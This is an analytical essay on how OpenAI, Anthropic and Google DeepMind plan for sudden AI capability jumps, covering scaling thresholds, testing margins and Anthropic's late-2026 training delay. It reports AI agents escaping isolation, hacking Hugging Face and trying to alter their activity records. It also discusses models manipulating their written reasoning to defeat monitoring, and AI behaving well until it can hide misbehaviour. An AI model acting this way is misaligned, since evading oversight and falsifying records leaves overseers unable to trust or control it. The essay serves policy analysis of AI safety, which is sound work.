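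The other reason is that AI may improve faster at capabilities research than at safety research. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. Progress in speeding up a training program is easier to score than progress in making AI honest in unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues say that more investment in AI for safety research may be necessary if capabilities research speeds up more, but they leave the details to future work. This lack of detail is a common complaint. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls AI companies' plans for accelerating safety research "nebulous".

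### OpenAI's change of view

OpenAI says it once expected a sudden arrival of AGI and no longer does. Its main example of the earlier view is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that it announced in February 2019. The company at first withheld the full model and published a version 8% of its size, MIT Technology Review reported.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month and one about half the size in August. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, and the company did so in November.

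In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, OpenAI writes that it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment". On that view, developers could only practise for AGI's arrival, which meant treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing models "aids rather than opposes safety".

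OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the original announcement of GPT-2, does not support this account. It warns that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse on a large scale. OpenAI also wanted to start a discussion about when researchers should withhold their work. The announcement does not mention a sudden arrival of AGI, and its reasons would apply equally well if progress were smooth. Staged release was also an early form of gradual deployment.

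Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who helped write the May 2019 update, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). The documents support his account. Some staff may well have expected AGI to arrive suddenly and been more cautious as a result, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason at the time.

The change of view dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". The company argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt. It hoped that releasing weaker systems first would lead to fewer situations where developers have only one chance to get something right.

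In 2023, OpenAI mainly described gradual change as something to aim for. It wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe", but it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly. It thought AI developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. By 2025, the company was arguing for releasing models on the premise that progress is continuous. This argument is less careful because it does not distinguish between progress that is smooth relative to inputs and progress that is slow over time. Developers need time to learn from each system, however smooth progress is relative to inputs.

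Gradual deployment also works only if the company deploys its best models. The 2025 statement allows for exceptions. If the risks become unacceptable, OpenAI might limit a model to trusted users or release only the tools the model has developed. That may be the right decision for a dangerous model, but the public then learns less from it.

### Anthropic's plan for surprises

Anthropic never based its plan on continuity. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that large models differ from small ones in ways that include "sudden, unpredictable changes". The company did not want to bet on one scenario, so it described three. In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, making AI safe takes a major scientific effort, and in the pessimistic one it is essentially impossible.

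These scenarios differ in how hard it is to make AI safe, not in how smoothly capability grows. But Anthropic noted that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists, and that its signs might be sudden and hard to spot. So it wanted to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not.

Anthropic also used the unpredictability of large models as a reason to build them. If some dangers appear only at large scale, researchers need large models to study them. This argument makes sense if the surprises are small enough to survive. But if a dangerous ability could appear without warning in the next model, training that model to find out is itself dangerous. Anthropic's strategy therefore also depends on surprises staying within limits, but the company did not specify them, whereas Google DeepMind later specified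 its own.

### What changed in 2026

By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had become more worried about the pace of progress. OpenAI had already begun to hedge in November 2025, when its *AI progress and recommendations* described one school of thought that expects AI to develop like earlier technologies and another that expects superintelligence to arrive at a speed humanity has never seen. In the second case, the company thought ordinary regulation might not achieve much. It also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

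Ten months later, Pachocki wrote that the current pace could probably be sustained into recursive self-improvement, and that the next few years would probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". By "jumps" he seems to mean large gains that follow the existing trend relative to inputs, not discontinuities, since he attributes most progress to greater computing power. Still, he is much less confident than OpenAI was in 2025 that developers can learn what they need from each system in time. He calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says that no lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer.

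One of Pachocki's examples is OpenAI's main way of checking how its models behave in new situations, which is to read the reasoning they write out before they act. He reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating it. Because the decline was gradual, OpenAI could see it before the method failed completely, but the company did not yet have a reliable replacement.

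In June 2026, Anthropic still expected most progress to come from small steps. It wrote that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. It worried that AI could do this work ever faster, and that small faults in a model's behaviour could grow as each model built the next. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, with ways to verify that every leading developer had done so.

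In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal limit on the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it as a "speed limit" meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit would keep progress slow enough for people to follow, whereas in Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues accept that progress may become extremely fast and try to make safety research equally fast.

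### If the assumption is wrong

The most serious criticism of these plans is that they fail when the danger is greatest. A sudden jump would make earlier tests a poor guide and might also produce abilities that the company had put off thinking about. A plan that works only with plenty of warning is most useful in cases that people could have handled fairly well anyway.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz makes a related criticism that applies even without a jump. Anyone who waits for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. If a danger doubles every four months and a response takes a year, the danger will have grown eightfold by the time the response is ready. A company can avoid this by preparing for the level of danger it predicts instead of the level it sees. Google DeepMind's plan calls for this, but OpenAI's emphasis on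 learning from deployment makes it easier to wait too long.

An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly even if its capabilities grow smoothly, because it might behave well until it could hide its misbehaviour completely. Developers who test step by step would miss this unless they also measured how well the AI could deceive them.

Shah and colleagues answer that no company can prepare for every possible jump. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and at the extreme it becomes "economically infeasible" to protect against everything. This is a good reply to anyone who demands protection against arbitrarily large jumps, because nobody can test safeguards for a superintelligence on a chatbot, and preparing for abilities that no model has leaves less time to deal with the ones that models do have.

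It is a weaker reason for having no plan at all for a moderate jump. Some precautions take fairly little effort. Both dramatic gains that Shah and colleagues describe followed large increases in training compute, so a company could train and test models at intermediate sizes and might then see gradual improvement where it would otherwise have seen a jump. That would not help if a new method made a model far more capable with the same compute. For that case, a company could decide in advance how far a model's scores must exceed the forecast before the company stops using the model, even internally.

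How much risk a company can accept also depends on whether it must keep building. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that never creating AGI would avoid its dangers, but they think the benefits are too great to give up. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. They do not think developers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, so they consider even smooth progress too risky at the current pace.

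The historical data suggest a less than 5% chance that AI capabilities will make a very large jump, relative to inputs, around human level. At that probability, it is reasonable to base the main safety plan on continuous progress, as long as developers also have a backup plan in case that assumption fails.

The idea of a sudden jump has influenced these plans even where their authors rejected it. Shah and colleagues considered all five of Yudkowsky's sources of discontinuity. They agreed that cycles and recursion could drastically speed up progress over time, but did not agree that any of the five would cause a jump relative to inputs. Albanie says that writing out the assumptions helped him think about when the company should abandon them. Considering the idea before rejecting it led Google DeepMind to set limits on acceptable surprises and a condition for starting again. OpenAI used its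 rejection of the idea as an argument for releasing models sooner.

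## What companies have done: thresholds, research goals and pauses

A company gives up little by making statements about safety, so its beliefs are easier to judge from rules that restrict it or a profitable model that it postpones. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI research automation, and less than three weeks later it announced that it was delaying its next model. Its record is therefore the best place to look for a change in behaviour.

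### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July 2026. Under it, Anthropic reaches the threshold for automated research if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

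The second way requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. The new rate must be twice both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not just extra staff or chips, must plausibly explain much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

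Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of nine times. At double the rate, the gain would be 81 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a normal yearly gain of 10 to 30 times, which would become 100 to 900 times.

The comparison with the past rules out some cases that might otherwise count. Suppose a capability index has been rising 14 points a year. A chip shortage would cut that to 7, but help from AI keeps it at 14. AI has then doubled what the rate would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic revised its policy in July to clarify that such a case would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

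A jump relative to inputs might not meet this second test either. If human researchers had an idea that made progress twice as fast, automation would not be the cause. The test describes case A, in which AI adds to the research effort and progress follows. Anthropic's other thresholds, for AI that could help make chemical or biological weapons and for AI that could carry out sabotage, apply however the ability arises.

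In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate progress, and it later split this into two levels. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but wrote that it was getting harder to be confident of this and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, which raised the threshold to AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

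This looks like moving the goalposts. In Anthropic's defence, it had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, the main step that crossing the lower level would have required.

### What happens when a company reaches the threshold

Anthropic does not have to stop when it meets the threshold. Its policy commits it to these measures:

- ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
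- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and tendencies
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- published reports on all of this, with at least one outside review

Anthropic did some of this work early, which is what a threshold is meant to prompt. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, by building an automated system and comparing its results with those of the paid outsiders.

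The policy also lists stricter standards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Under these standards, a developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal its models, that no employee, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic writes of the standards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

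Until the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the research threshold, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, and Anthropic's are worse. Neither situation covers a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

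Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governance body, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. Outside reviewers can criticise the decision in public but cannot block it.

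OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar thresholds in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its leadership would decide, with advice from an internal safety group. Google DeepMind set one threshold at AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress, and another at AI that could replace, at a similar cost, any Google team working on better AI. It mainly recommended tighter security for such models.

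OpenAI's 2025 rule set stricter requirements at its threshold than Anthropic's current rule does, but it would have taken effect much later. It applied only after a fivefold speed-up had lasted for months, whereas Anthropic requires only a doubling and can act on a forecast.

### Safety margins between tests

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a precaution against jumps. If a company tests one model and then trains a much larger one, the larger model may pass a threshold without the company noticing. Anthropic therefore planned to repeat its tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It also tested every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training. It aimed for a buffer as well, counting a model as safely below a threshold only if six times as much effective compute would not take it past.

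Together, the two numbers leave some room for error. If a model is at least six times below the threshold and the next test comes after fourfold growth, the next model should still be 1.5 times below it. To cross the threshold by then, capabilities would have to jump relative to inputs.

Measuring the interval between tests in compute also makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, it takes five to seven months to grow fourfold. If it grows twice as fast, it takes about two and a half to three and a half months.

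Anthropic found these rules difficult to follow. After the first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It did not know how to predict confidently what a model would do with six times as much effective compute. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

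In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much a model's results would improve with further progress. A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from this period let the company deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

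These changes have a practical rationale, since a rushed test can also miss a dangerous ability. But the buffer existed to protect against sudden jumps in ability, and Anthropic justified doing without it partly by arguing that progress was smooth.

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. The policy no longer has a testing interval based on compute. Previously, fourfold growth in effective compute triggered new tests. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow ten- to thirtyfold in six months.

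The separate analyses are supposed to cover that gap, but the one for internal models depends on Anthropic first noticing that the risk has increased. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before models go into internal use, which should help. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". So the company still recognises that a jump relative to inputs is possible, although it has dropped the numerical margin that guarded against one.

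### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold in a document for investors. Before selling shares to the public for the first time, it had to file a description of its business and risks, and it revised this filing twice. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
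| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

According to the last version, Anthropic had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, the company had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That assessment of a single model is compatible with the later statement, which concerns where the company's research is heading.

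Companies have good reason to act on a forecast, because test scores for a finished model reflect research done months earlier. A company that waits for the scores to show a doubling will respond late. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

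But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted its forecasts, along with other material, from METR's assessment. The announcement is also weak evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice, because companies that sell shares have a legal duty to disclose important risks, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that progress was about to accelerate.

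The announcement had little visible effect on the rules. Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom, and Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

It is unclear which duties apply. For example, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the research threshold. If Anthropic as a company has met the threshold but none of its models has, it could argue that this requirement does not yet apply.

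### The delay and the waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced more concrete steps on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes them as first steps towards following rules that he wants governments to impose on all leading developers.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend) and security than it had at the time, including better protection for the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that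 the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

The second step is a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the waiting period is an experiment, and that the company has also paused model launches and given outside evaluators access similar to employees'.

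Waiting 14 days to use a new model delays progress by less than 14 days because researchers can keep working with the previous one. If the new model would make them twice as fast, they spend two weeks on work that would have taken one, so they lose a week. If it would make them only 20% faster, they lose a little over two days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come before AI reaches the level he worries about. The six waits add up to 84 days, even if researchers do nothing during them. If every new model makes researchers twice as fast, the total is 42 days.

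The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its forecasting model. Lifland gives the median delays if developers kept up the waiting periods throughout the takeoff:

| Length of wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

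The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland and his colleagues still want an even longer wait.

They estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use what the company has learned since November. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every new model.

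Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Releasing a product six weeks late could lose Anthropic customers. But if the delay sets back its most advanced capabilities by only a few days, the company also loses little ground in the race to automate research. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although the rise may have had other causes.

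A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public false claim. But a pause that happened to suit the company's schedule would involve no lie to expose. The embedded evaluators could settle this by reporting when Anthropic had originally planned to start the run and how it used the chips instead.

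The waiting period and the delay are still the kind of evidence that interviews with company researchers lacked. The researchers described many discussions of an intelligence explosion but no decision that resulted from them. Another reader says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If the number is large, this could be a bigger sacrifice for the company than the delay.

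### The goal of automating research

The companies taking these precautions are also trying to build what they are worried about. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A public target like this affects hiring, chip spending and the choice of research projects every day, while a safety threshold affects them only when someone decides that the company has reached it.

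Anthropic has no equivalent date, but its plans suggest a similar goal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing as saying that the core of the company's business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that the company will not slow down by itself, apart from letting in outside evaluators. The November steps went slightly further.

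Amodei would say there is no contradiction. Companies have long used AI for routine parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data. He distinguishes this from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks no company should do that, and wants a rule that draws the line somewhere between the two.

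Research could become many times faster, and far more dangerous, even if people still approved the plans. A company could reach OpenAI's 2028 target and truthfully say it had not crossed Amodei's line.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals

Outside groups had been urging AI companies to slow down since at least 2023. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. The letter did not commit any company to anything, but it showed that many employees wanted the option of slowing development down.

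Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

The other was an incident at OpenAI. Chan and colleagues describe how the company set roughly 1,200 AI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet.

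In November he proposed a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. The government could block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

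The last part requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is. Lifland and his colleagues support giving the government this power, but expect the judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. They would prefer a cap on the computing power companies can use for AI research. A cap limits an input, so officials could enforce it without first agreeing on what a model can do. It would also slow progress before a dangerous ability appears, which matters if the ability might appear suddenly.

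David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules they can afford but new competitors cannot. It has some force, because risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a 90-day wait for every developer keeps the leading company ahead.

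Other parts of the plan fit the charge poorly. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new law should not protect companies from being sued. A company seeking protection through regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. The proposals would probably help Anthropic in some ways and hurt it in others, but the company's motives do not determine whether a waiting period would work.

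### Competition as an explanation

Companies would do much of this even if they thought only about their rivals. Anthropic cited competition as the reason for its biggest policy change, dropping its unconditional promise in February. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Chan and colleagues also note that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive advantage.

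A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses numbers to show why a developer might not stop alone. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling. The argument is valid, but every developer can make it. If each thinks it is the most careful, they will all continue and believe they are acting responsibly.

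Competition may also explain why Anthropic was able to slow down in November. The same commenter suggests that Chinese developers had fallen further behind because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' outputs, and says that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn. If both are true, slowing down barely changed Anthropic's position relative to its competitors.

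Amodei thinks competition can also help safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example therefore also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

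Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait itself and proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. This fits the competitive explanation, which predicts that a company will take small steps alone but ask for large ones only if its rivals must take them too. A company that sincerely feared an intelligence explosion, and believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing, would do the same. The pattern does show that rivals limit how far one company will go, whatever it believes.

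### Did awareness of a jump change anything?

To show that the idea of a sudden jump changed a company's behaviour, a precaution should require the company to give something up. The company should say it acted because it feared a jump, and that fear should explain the timing better than other events do. Ideally, the precaution would also be largely pointless if progress stayed smooth relative to inputs.

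| Step by Anthropic | Date | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after fourfold growth, with a sixfold buffer | 2023 | passing a threshold between tests |
| Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | misuse for cyberattacks |
| Delay to pretraining | November 2026 | theft of the model, and alignment |
| 14-day wait before use in capabilities research | November 2026 | acceleration through recursive self-improvement |
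| Pause in model launches | November 2026 | misuse |

Only Anthropic's 2023 margins were mainly a precaution against a jump in capability relative to inputs, and the company has since dropped them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in response to something like a jump in the model's skill at attacking software. But it acted after seeing that skill, and would have had the same reason to act if the skill had developed gradually.

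The company says its two-week wait before using a new model in capabilities research is a response to the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But the wait would make just as much sense if progress followed inputs perfectly, because it limits how fast one of those inputs can grow.

The timing also suggests a response to acceleration. The September essay followed a summer of faster progress and the incident at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that by 19 October Anthropic was planning a policy on the speed of research. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the threshold announcement and the delay came later that month. Someone who feared a jump would have wanted precautions before this evidence appeared, because a jump might have given no warning.

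Amodei writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This view is sensible if progress is smooth, but waiting for better models to study is much riskier if capabilities might jump past the intermediate ones.

Outside criticism may also have influenced Anthropic's reporting. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR recommended including evidence that would reveal acceleration earlier. The August report included such indicators, according to Zinner, though this does not prove that the review caused the change.

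Anthropic's next decisions should be more informative. In January it must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start pretraining, and extending the pause would put it at a disadvantage if rivals were releasing new models at the time. Its framework on the pace of development is due by 15 January 2027. A rule against using any model that scored far above forecast, even internally, would be a clear precaution against a jump. A longer waiting period would be further evidence of concern about acceleration.
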